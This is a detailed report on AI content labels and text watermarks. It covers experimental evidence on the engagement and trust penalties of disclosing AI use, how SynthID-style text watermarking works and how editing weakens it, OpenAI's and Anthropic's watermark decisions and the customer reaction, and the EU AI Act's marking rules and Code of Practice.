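The largest penalties come from social media posts that appeal to emotion. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. People viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures had a label of "human-created", "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the approximate fall in emotional engagement compared with human-created content:

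| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Rational, such as an explanation of a product | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Participants were also less willing to like or share posts with an AI label. Wessel's explanation is that people use social media to connect with other people, so they object most when a machine seems to have replaced the person behind an emotional post.

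These figures may overstate what a creator would lose on Instagram. The human-made posts in the experiments were labelled "human-created", whereas most human-made posts on Instagram have no label. Part of the gap may therefore have come from that label making people respond more favourably. Participants also reported how they felt and what they would do, which may differ from what they do when scrolling. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports observational data from TikTok that suggest a smaller loss, with 7–8% fewer likes on posts that disclose AI use.

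Labels have less effect on engagement when the post isn't personal. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans a post containing a misleading AI image that had circulated online. An "AI-Generated" label made people less likely to believe the post, but reduced their stated willingness to share it by no more than 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. People may share a picture because it is funny or topical, whether or not they believe it.

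AI labels may reduce the effect of written arguments even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages on 1,601 people and found them just as persuasive with an AI label. An argument can be sound no matter who wrote it, but a holiday photograph means much less to a follower if nobody took the trip. News falls between the two. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of a representative sample of British adults, an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

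*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the pictures they like to human artists. The penalty for an AI label may therefore be largest for AI pictures that viewers admired and had assumed were human-made. The study proposes this as a hypothesis to test and has no data on purchases.

### Trust in people who admit using AI

Professionals who disclose AI use risk losing clients' trust in them as well as in their work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same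 way.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the experiments. A law that makes everyone disclose may stop honest designers from losing clients to those who hide their AI use, but clients may still trust all of them less. A 20% fall in trust does not mean a 20% fall in income, since a client may still hire a less trusted designer who is quick or cheap.

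Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use. Honesty is therefore better than getting caught, but it may still be worse than successfully hiding the truth. If disclosure costs D, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is q, hiding pays when

q × E < D

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and being exposed lowers it by 40% (the second figure is invented). Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%. A watermark that clients can easily check raises that chance, so it can make disclosure the better choice without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

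### Wording, timing and detail

The wording of a label affects how much it lowers belief in a post. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023, placing each label in a small banner below the image. Participants did an unrelated task before rating their belief in the post. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. In the second experiment, a label warning that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, equivalent to a fall to about the 37th percentile.

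Participants rated the "AI-Generated" label as more informative about how the image was made than a label about its truthfulness. A platform could therefore use it to inform people with little loss of activity, which should reassure companies that fear labels, at least for the kind of news images tested. A platform that wants to stop hoaxes from spreading would need something stronger. But the evidence is three years old, and many participants knew little about AI at the time.

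Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 and found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost the same effect, reducing perceived authenticity by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. But the small print under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so both groups received much the same information.

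Creators have good reason to prefer milder terms. In the experiments by Seeger and colleagues, the penalty for "AI-enhanced" was about half that for "AI-generated". In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes while they viewed ads labeled "human made", "AI assisted" or "AI generated". The more automation the label implied, the less authentic the ad seemed. Labels also drew early glances away from the persuasive parts of the ad. An accurate "AI-edited" label could therefore spare photographers part of the penalty, which Meta's vague "AI info" can't do. The smaller penalty would also tempt other creators to label generated pictures as edited, so the distinction needs to be backed by a reliable record.

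The timing of a label also changes its effects. Kerim and colleagues found that the effects were stronger when the label appeared before the ad. Seeger and colleagues found that, for AI-enhanced emotional posts, disclosing AI use after people had seen the post recovered about 13 percentage points of emotional engagement. For fully AI-generated posts, late disclosure recovered nothing, perhaps because people felt deceived. Meta puts its notice about edited pictures in a menu, which probably helps photographers, but only because many viewers never open the menu.

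In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but did not change how much participants intended to engage. For news, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures reduced trust, and described a trade-off between readers' wish for more information and their trust in the article. A provider could probably attach the detailed history that Content Credentials allow without putting viewers off much more than a short label would. Viewers would still need a short label first so they know the history is there, since few would open it otherwise.

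### Whether people notice and understand the label

A label can't hurt a creator among viewers who never see it. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they missed the banner at first, even though they were looking at a single post. More people would miss it in a busy feed.

In the MediaScience test, a text label during the first three seconds of the ad raised awareness of AI use by 28%, and one that stayed throughout raised it by 36%. An icon raised awareness least, although 42% of participants said they preferred it. Advertisers might also prefer an icon because fewer viewers notice the AI use, and companies that cite customer preference in favor of a discreet mark may have this motive.

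*Signals of Provenance* (2025) interviewed sighted people and people who were blind or had low vision about AI labels on real platforms. Participants liked one-line labels, but blind participants often missed them because the interface was hard to navigate with a screen reader. One participant would never have found YouTube's notice in the expanded description. Another took its wording about altered or synthetic content to mean that someone had edited the video, but not necessarily with AI. A third found it misleading that an AI label alternated with the post's location in the same spot.

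Plain wording is easier to understand. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, summarises earlier research in which people correctly linked "AI Generated" to AI content but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The stronger words may suit a hoax but would be unfair to an illustrator who uses AI. The paper also describes an experiment in which all ten label designs convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content, though people trusted some designs more than others.

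Experiments that direct people's attention to a label measure the penalty among those who see it. In a real feed, the creator's average loss is roughly

average loss = share of viewers who notice × loss among those who notice

In an invented example, a label reduces engagement by 30% among people who notice it. If 20% of viewers notice, the creator loses 6% of total engagement. If the platform makes the label prominent enough for 80% to notice, the creator loses 24%, but four times as many people learn that the content is AI-generated. Creators are therefore likely to resist labels more as the labels become more effective, and a platform can reduce complaints by keeping its labels small.

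Wessel believes platforms do this deliberately, and cites how rarely people interact with Meta's labels. The low rate doesn't prove that Meta intended people to miss them, but the incentive he describes does exist.

### How labels change what people think of everything else

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested whether the implied truth effect occurs with AI pictures. They showed each participant 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label reduced the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.09. Seeing labels on other posts raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

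Some of that increase is desirable, because people should trust genuine photographs. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The study was too small to show whether the two really differed.

A simple calculation puts the side effect in proportion. Suppose unlabelled AI images gain the full 0.019 however many others have labels. Labelling then reduces the average perceived authenticity of AI images as long as it covers more than

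0.019 / (0.091 + 0.019) ≈ 17%

of them. The platforms audited in September 2026 labelled 61% of test uploads and 33% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects, so their labels probably do more good than harm by this measure. But an average treats all fakes alike. A propagandist who removes the marks from a fake gets the extra credibility that other people's honest labels have created.

Explaining the system to viewers may not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that when false news carried warnings, unlabelled items gained credibility even after researchers explained the labelling policy. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures. Viewers wrongly treat a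 label about a picture's origin as evidence of whether the caption is true.

Marking genuine items may work better. Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss research on false headlines in which adding "Verified" labels to true stories removed the undeserved boost for unlabelled ones. They suggest a "human-made" label could do the same for pictures. Signed camera records could support such a label.

Partial labelling may also increase the disclosure penalty. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an older experiment on Airbnb profiles, in which people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing. If the same is true of pictures, the penalty could shrink as AI becomes normal in a market such as product photography, and remain high where most work is still human.

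### The missing comparison: logos and neutral labels

No experiment appears to compare a brand logo with a neutral label on the same content. The nearest evidence is *AI generated or AI modified*, a focus group study with 14 participants that did not compare logos. Some participants thought AI-labelled posts looked trendy, while others took them for advertisements or assumed they were fake. An AI label can evidently seem promotional even without a company's name, but the sample is too small to show how common that reaction is.

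A suitable experiment would show people a feed of real and AI-generated videos. Each participant would see the AI videos marked in one of five ways: no mark, a familiar generator's logo, an invented logo, the word "AI", or the familiar logo with "AI" beside it. Every mark would have the same size and position. Comparing the two logos would separate the effect of knowing the brand from the effect of seeing any symbol. The researchers would record what participants shared, then ask them which videos were AI-generated and which companies they remembered. They would also mark a few of the real videos to find out how easily a forged logo or label discredits genuine footage.

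The study would need about 390 participants in each group, or roughly 1,950 in total, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who recognise an AI video. Comparing every pair of marks would require more participants. A second part of the study could let creators pay to remove each mark from their own videos at randomly chosen prices. If they paid as much to remove "AI" as to remove a logo, their main objection would be to disclosure. If they paid much more to remove the logo, a provider could keep more of its output visibly marked by using the "AI" mark instead.

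## Whether customers leave when text is watermarked

Like other invisible marks, a text watermark does not advertise its provider. Customers also have more to fear from a mark in text than from one in a picture, since many of them hand in essays, reports and code as their own work. Text is therefore the clearest test of whether fear of disclosure drives customers away. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which surveyed its users in 2023 and then did not release its text watermark, and Anthropic, which announced a worldwide one in August 2026.

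### How the watermark gets into the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue equally well with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words of a finished text fit the choices the key favors.

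Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID method for text, in which candidate words compete in a tournament. One simplified round works as follows:

1. The model draws two candidates according to its own probabilities. Both may be the same word.
2. A formula combines the key with the preceding words and gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores are as unpredictable as coin tosses.
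3. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

The detector needs only the text and the key. It recalculates the score of each word and counts the 1s. In text without the watermark, about half the words score 1. In watermarked text, two different candidates both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner scores 1 three times in four. If both candidates are the same word, the tournament changes nothing. The expected share of 1s is therefore

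3/4 − c/4

where c is the chance that the model draws the same word twice. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, c is 1/2 and the share is 62.5%. If only one word will do, c is 1 and the share is 50%, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code often leaves just as little freedom, although a programmer's comments within the code can hold some of the pattern.

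Short passages are difficult because a surplus of 1s could easily be luck. This table assumes that every choice is between two equally likely words and that the detector may wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages:

| Open choices in the passage | 1s needed to report a watermark | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 12% |
| 100 | 62 | 58% |
| 400 | 224 | Over 99% |

SynthID runs several rounds for each word, so it gets more evidence from each choice, but it still needs places where more than one word would fit. A page full of names and dates may have few of them.

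A company could try to detect its model's text without a watermark key by checking whether the model would have written the same words. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that this would be very expensive and would wrongly flag many people who write like Claude. A person is far less likely to reproduce a watermark by accident.

### What editing does to it

OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector finds about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

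The drop is so steep partly because, in a method like Anthropic's, each word's score also depends on the words before it. Suppose OpenAI's method works the same way and uses the two preceding words. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance that a word and the two before it all stay unchanged is 0.75³, or 42%. Losing the other 58% of the evidence would lower an 80% detection rate to about 16%, close to OpenAI's figure.

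Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, expects that people could remove Claude's watermark by having another company's model rephrase the text. They would have to change many words because they can't tell which ones hold the pattern, and the text might get worse. Before Anthropic announced any watermark, James Padolsey had already built Declaude, a tool that turns "AI-flavored" writing into plain prose. A thorough rewrite for style would also weaken the mark. People who want to hide AI use can therefore do so with little effort, while those who paste Claude's answers unchanged into long documents are the easiest to detect.

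### OpenAI's shelved watermark

OpenAI could have watermarked ChatGPT's text long before the law required it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had had a watermark and a matching detector ready for about a year. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided between acting responsibly and protecting its income.

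The Journal described two surveys from 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

These answers are compatible, because the first survey asked the general public, who would benefit from detection, while the second asked customers, who might be caught. A provider that wants to keep its customers will give more weight to the second. But that survey asked what users would do if only OpenAI watermarked its text, so its results don't show what they would do if every major rival did the same. Users who said they would use it less could have meant anything from using another tool for one essay to leaving altogether. If all of them reduced their use by a tenth, OpenAI would lose about 3% of its total use.

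OpenAI gave other reasons in public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said the watermark was easy to defeat by altering the whole text and might stigmatise people who don't speak English as their first language. Both concerns are reasonable. OpenAI's later figures on editing support the first, and the second is plausible because someone writing in a second language may use ChatGPT only to correct grammar. But both reasons were also convenient for OpenAI, which had just learned how many users disliked the idea.

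### Anthropic marks everyone's text

Anthropic announced its watermark in the week of 10 August 2026. It cited the European Union's AI Act, whose marking rules had taken effect on 2 August, and a related code of practice it had signed in July. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched from 2 August support marking from the start, and the company is adding it to older ones. The mark applies worldwide, and Anthropic lists no way to opt out. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation.

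Customers can't avoid the watermark by buying access to Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic adds it at the model level. Many image watermarks, by contrast, disappear when another company runs the model. Anthropic's approach also prevents it from quietly exempting the customers who complain most.

Anthropic said it included the rest of the world because it had no "durable way to scope it by region". Raschka found this puzzling, since the watermark works while the model is generating text and needs no retraining. One of his readers suggested a legal explanation: the Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude in Europe, where people may use text that Claude produced elsewhere. Anthropic may therefore have preferred to mark too much text rather than risk marking too little.

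By early December the policy still applied worldwide and covered 19 models. Six of the older ones may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Some technically skilled customers can therefore avoid the watermark, but only if they don't need the newest models.

### Does it make the writing worse?

Some of the anger was about the quality of Claude's prose. The technology writer John Gruber argues in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants the most precise word every time, and concludes that a system that sometimes favors a different word must "by definition" make the text worse.

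This doesn't follow, because the model doesn't always choose its best word even without a watermark. Suppose it gives "grey" a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%. In the tournament, both candidates are "grey" 49% of the time and both are "overcast" 9% of the time. In the remaining 42%, the key is equally likely to favor either word, so "grey" gains another 21 percentage points, for a total of 70%. The key may make "overcast" more likely in one sentence and less likely in another. Gruber's complaint is therefore about random choice, which Claude used before it had a watermark.

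His objection is stronger against the method he describes, which changes the model's probabilities by sorting words into green and red lists and making the green ones more likely. Google adds to the confusion by saying publicly that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", while Anthropic says its version changes only the source of the randomness. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) reports that many of Gruber's readers disputed how anyone could define or measure quality, and that some denied that a watermark affects it at all.

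In the largest test, Google served users about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and compared how often people clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The watermarked responses had a 0.01% higher thumbs-up rate and a 0.02% lower thumbs-down rate, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Gruber dismisses this evidence because, he argues, nobody clicks thumbs-down when a chatbot recommends bananas instead of pineapple. He is right that the buttons are a crude measure of style. Google also calculated the rates only from responses that people chose to rate, so the comparison rests on fewer than 20 million judgments. Better evidence comes from a separate study in which, according to Anthropic, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same from its internal tests but gives no figures. A careful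 stylist might still notice something these tests missed, such as less variety when asking for the same passage several times, which may happen because the same preceding words always favor the same candidate. But the critics have not shown that readers can tell the difference.

Gruber, citing Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, also reports that the European code's drafters set 200 tokens as the length at which it begins to apply. This threshold is sensible, since OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited passages of that length and would presumably miss more of the shorter ones. Claude's short answers still carry the watermark, however, because Anthropic applies it to all text from supported models. A study for the European Commission (2026) had already found the available techniques promising but immature, based on criteria including robustness, resistance to forgery and ease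 of checking.

### Who cancelled, and why

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had said on X that they were cancelling Claude because of the watermark. It interviewed four of them, and some supplied confirmation that they had cancelled, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement.

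One of the four was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had subscribed to Claude Max, a plan that starts at $100 a month. According to a Chinese summary of the interviews, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议* (2026), he used Claude mostly for programming, but also for research and editing. He worried that his own writing would carry the watermark after Claude translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations, and that this could cause trouble in places with strict rules on AI. He moved to Cursor and Grok.

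Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude* describes another customer who used AI for translation and code review. He feared that clients would find a watermark in the code he delivered, question who wrote it and perhaps impose contractual penalties. He chose Chinese providers instead.

Their fears were partly justified. Claude picks every word of a translation, so the result contains the full watermark even if a person wrote the original. Correcting a spelling mistake or citation leaves almost no room for a watermark, and most code leaves little. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press offices that use Claude to tidy up or translate releases written by people. A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text, but a suspicious client may conclude that Claude wrote it.

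Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some other customers admitted they wanted to hide their use of AI from clients or teachers who expected a human to do the work. These customers have the most reason to leave, and also the most reason to give a more respectable explanation, such as the quality of the prose. The reasons people post in public are therefore a poor guide to how many are avoiding the disclosure penalty.

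The watermark does not account for every cancellation posted in August. Gizmodo found that some people also blamed an unrelated news story about the chief executive's family. Fortune (2026) had already reported in April that several heavy users had cancelled Claude over the declining performance of its programming tool, Claude Code.

### OpenAI limits its mark to Europe

In August, Information Age expected OpenAI to follow Anthropic and watermark text worldwide. The plan OpenAI presented on 5 October was much narrower. Within weeks, the company would watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. It would let API customers everywhere decide whether to watermark theirs. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) calls the system textGrain.

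OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations" and says that researchers will get access to detection first. This caution makes sense because, with a false positive rate of around 1%, a university that checked 5,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 50. Limiting access also prevents teachers and employers, at least for now, from using detection to check the work of OpenAI's customers.

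Giving API customers a choice suggests that OpenAI sees two groups with opposite wishes. In August, OpenAI explained on its help page that it wanted to extend its marks to text so that customers and developers could meet their own transparency obligations. A company that publishes AI text in Europe may want the watermark as proof of compliance, while a developer of a writing app for Americans has no such need.

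OpenAI's plan weakens Anthropic's explanation but doesn't refute it. OpenAI evidently thinks it can identify its European users well enough, but its method may miss people who hide their location, as well as text that reaches Europe from elsewhere. The two companies may have judged the legal risk differently. Economic theory predicted that providers would limit unpopular marks to places where their rivals must use them too. That prediction has held for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

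### What the missing figures could show

For about two months, Claude customers faced much the same situation that had been described to ChatGPT users in 2023. Anthropic had committed to watermarking text everywhere, while ChatGPT, its best-known rival, was not yet watermarking any. Customers who objected could switch to ChatGPT. Switching to Gemini might not have avoided watermarks, because Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

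Anthropic could not have described its cancellations as normal if nearly 30% of Claude's subscribers had left at once, so its statement is good evidence against a sudden exodus. It is very weak evidence about smaller losses, because it came within days of the announcement. If a company has a million subscribers and 5% of them cancel each month, about 8,300 cancel in five days. If that number normally varies by 5%, another 400 cancellations would not stand out, and 400 is several times the number of people who complained on X.

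The statement also came before the watermark could have caused most customers any trouble. The Next Web (2026) dates the start of marking to 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic was still describing it as a feature of future models. Some customers who cancelled may never have received watermarked text. Other customers may have planned to leave when their subscription came up for renewal, or kept paying for Claude but used a different product for sensitive work. A count of cancellations would miss both groups, and switching products for sensitive work is closer to what ChatGPT users had said they would do.

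The comparison with 2023 is also difficult because the survey covered ChatGPT users in general, while those who cancelled in August were paying for Claude, often to write code, where the watermark is weak. The apparent gap between what users said in 2023 and what they did in 2026 may therefore partly reflect different people doing different tasks. Surveys like this probably overstate how many customers will leave, since threatening to leave in a questionnaire takes little effort, but this episode can't show by how much.

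Card payments could partly show whether customers leave. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article from March 2026, describes an analysis of purchases by about 28 million American consumers, which found Claude gaining paid subscribers in record numbers. No comparable figures for August or later appear to be public. Such figures would also leave out business contracts, and they could show Claude gaining subscribers overall even if some left because of the watermark.

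OpenAI is in a better position to measure the effect, because it marks ChatGPT's text in one region and not in others. It could compare how cancellations changed in each:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

In an invented example, monthly cancellations rise from 5.0% to 5.6% in the EU and from 5.0% to 5.2% in the United States. The 0.2-point rise in both places probably has other causes, such as a rival's new model, so the watermark would account for the remaining 0.4 points of the EU increase. That would be 4,000 extra cancellations a month for every million EU subscribers. OpenAI could also compare how many messages people send, to find customers who stay but use ChatGPT less. The result would still be uncertain if other changes affected only the EU, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish it.

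Any figures from 2026 would also come from a period when hardly anyone could detect the watermark. In early December, Anthropic's detector was still in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions, and to selected businesses that had to check their own output. Most clients and employers had no access, so most customers who feared exposure had not yet faced much risk. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, and more customers may leave once an ordinary client can paste a report into the detector, especially if a rival still keeps its own detector closed.

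## How marking laws change the commercial calculation

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited European law when they announced their text watermarks. Such laws take some commercial decisions away from companies but not others. In the European Union and California, a provider must now include the hidden mark, but it may still charge customers to remove a visible logo. China requires a visible label, but a provider may omit it if a customer asks. India also requires a visible label, and providers may not let anyone remove it.

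### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the pictures, video, sound and text their systems generate, and to make them detectable as AI output. Deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, must disclose when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

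These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but deployers had no grace period. Nobody has to mark pictures or videos from before August.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the provider's duty to machine-readable marks and treat visible marks as optional. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but authorities will probably follow them. Their broad definition of deepfakes includes a realistic video of a person who doesn't exist, but not one of an elephant driving a car.

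People who post deepfakes on social media purely for fun have no duty to label them, but those who regularly earn money from such posts do. This duty applies even to people posting from outside Europe if their audience foreseeably includes Europeans. The creator of a popular series of fake arrests might therefore have to label every clip, while the thousands of people who repost the clips would not.

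Advertisers lose more freedom. In a click experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University, AI-made ads did better than human-made ones when unlabelled and worse when labelled. EU law now requires a label on ads that contain deepfakes. But this duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever controls the use of AI. A company that commissions an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, so clients have a reason not to ask about AI use.

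A fine also makes exposure more expensive for a designer who hides AI use that the law requires them to disclose. Suppose disclosure would cost a freelance designer €2,000 in lost work and exposure would cost €4,000. Without a fine, hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the designer's turnover is €60,000 a year, the largest possible fine is €1,800, which would lower the threshold to about 34%. The fine discourages hiding, but a client who can easily check for a watermark may discourage it more.

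The maximum fine for most large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this lower limit also applies to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms that break the marking rule. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. If leaving out hidden marks earned that start-up an extra €20,000 a year, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the yearly chance of punishment exceeded one in three. Authorities can also order a company to correct a product or withdraw it from the market, which may deter a start-up more than the fine.

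### What providers don't have to mark

Some of the customers who left Claude over its watermark were objecting to marks that European law doesn't require. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, including comments. They also count AI translations and grammar corrections as minor alterations that need no mark. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, which goes further than the Commission's reading of the law. That may be simplest for a general chatbot, because Anthropic would otherwise have to determine whether each answer was a translation or a new text. Still, Anthropic could have told these customers that its own design was at least partly responsible for the marks they objected to.

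The guidelines further support Anthropic's decision to apply the watermark worldwide. The European Commission excuses incidental or unforeseeable use of a system's output in Europe, but only if the provider doesn't offer the system in the EU. Anthropic sells Claude there, so it couldn't rely on that excuse for a text that an American customer later sent to Paris.

The marking duty also distinguishes minor photo retouching from edits that change a picture's meaning, which Meta's "Made with AI" label failed to do. Photographers can remove dust spots or red-eye and make small color corrections without triggering the duty. Removing a person from the scene triggers it if the removal changes what the picture means. Providers of editing software can therefore leave trivial retouching unmarked, but they will have to decide which edits count as trivial.

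### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but doesn't name a method. To fill that gap, independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which was published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. The law firm Reed Smith reports that on 8 and 9 July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance.

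Companies that sign the section for providers promise to mark pictures, video, sound and text in formatted files such as PDFs with both a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so a watermark is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs none. A company may later switch to a single method if it can prove that the method works at least as well as the two combined.

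IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the description of the signed record. If so, the Code has created a market for C2PA certificates and software without naming the standard. The Code also rules out relying on metadata alone, as most of the large image companies in the Maastricht audit did. The Chinese metadata that ten video models carried in TokenRhythm's tests would not be enough either, because outside buyers couldn't verify who had written it.

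The Code limits what signatories may do with existing marks. Where feasible, a signatory's AI tool must keep any provenance metadata in pictures that customers upload. The signatory's terms of use must forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata. Signatories also promise not to sell or advertise tools meant to defeat machine-readable marks. None of these promises covers visible logos.

Detectors must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run very large numbers of checks if the detector is expensive to run. Every signatory must give journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups unlimited free access. Google signed this section, so it will need to give these groups access without the limits on its public SynthID site. Researchers could then measure how often the detector fails.

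Because text watermarks are less reliable, the Code makes an exception that allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves. This exception covers Anthropic's decision to keep its detector from the general public.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can let a shared tool pass queries to each company's detector, build a joint detector, or mark the content with a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. A signpost would spare viewers from guessing the provider, without advertising the company to people who aren't checking.

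The Code also covers products that close, as Sora did. A company that withdraws its detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities. This preserves some ability to trace old videos, but not for ordinary viewers.

Companies still choose how to test their marks. Under the Code, watermarks should survive screenshots, cropping, and printing and scanning as far as is feasible. But until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, and they don't have to hire outside experts.

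### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 must have signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In August, Indicator had counted 82 signatories to the provider section.

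These figures are a poor guide to how much AI content is marked. The list of 103 includes the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, but also a few companies that produce a large share of the world's AI images and text.

Adobe, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. None appears to have publicly refused to sign, and not signing isn't a violation. Adobe's absence is surprising because it already sells a combination of signed metadata and watermarks. A company outside the Code must show that its own measures are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will judge those measures individually.

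Signing the Code also has commercial benefits. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) promises a place on a public list "demonstrating their commitment to transparent AI", less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. Authorities may also reduce a fine for a company that has kept to the Code. As with membership of C2PA's bodies, companies get some of the reputational benefit before anyone has checked their marks. With the Code, however, authorities can demand evidence from signatories and fine those that break the law.

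### An icon that promotes nobody

Deployers who sign the Code may label deepfakes with a free EU icon or design their own. Either way, the main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", or the local equivalent where national law doesn't allow English. A company could put its logo beside the letters, but a logo alone, such as the Sora cloud or the Gemini sparkle, would not be a valid label under the Code.

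The icon has three versions: "AI generated", "AI modified" and a plain "AI". Users don't have to credit the Commission. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with a written explanation better than those without. The tests compared different AI icons, so they can't show how a neutral label performs against a company's logo.

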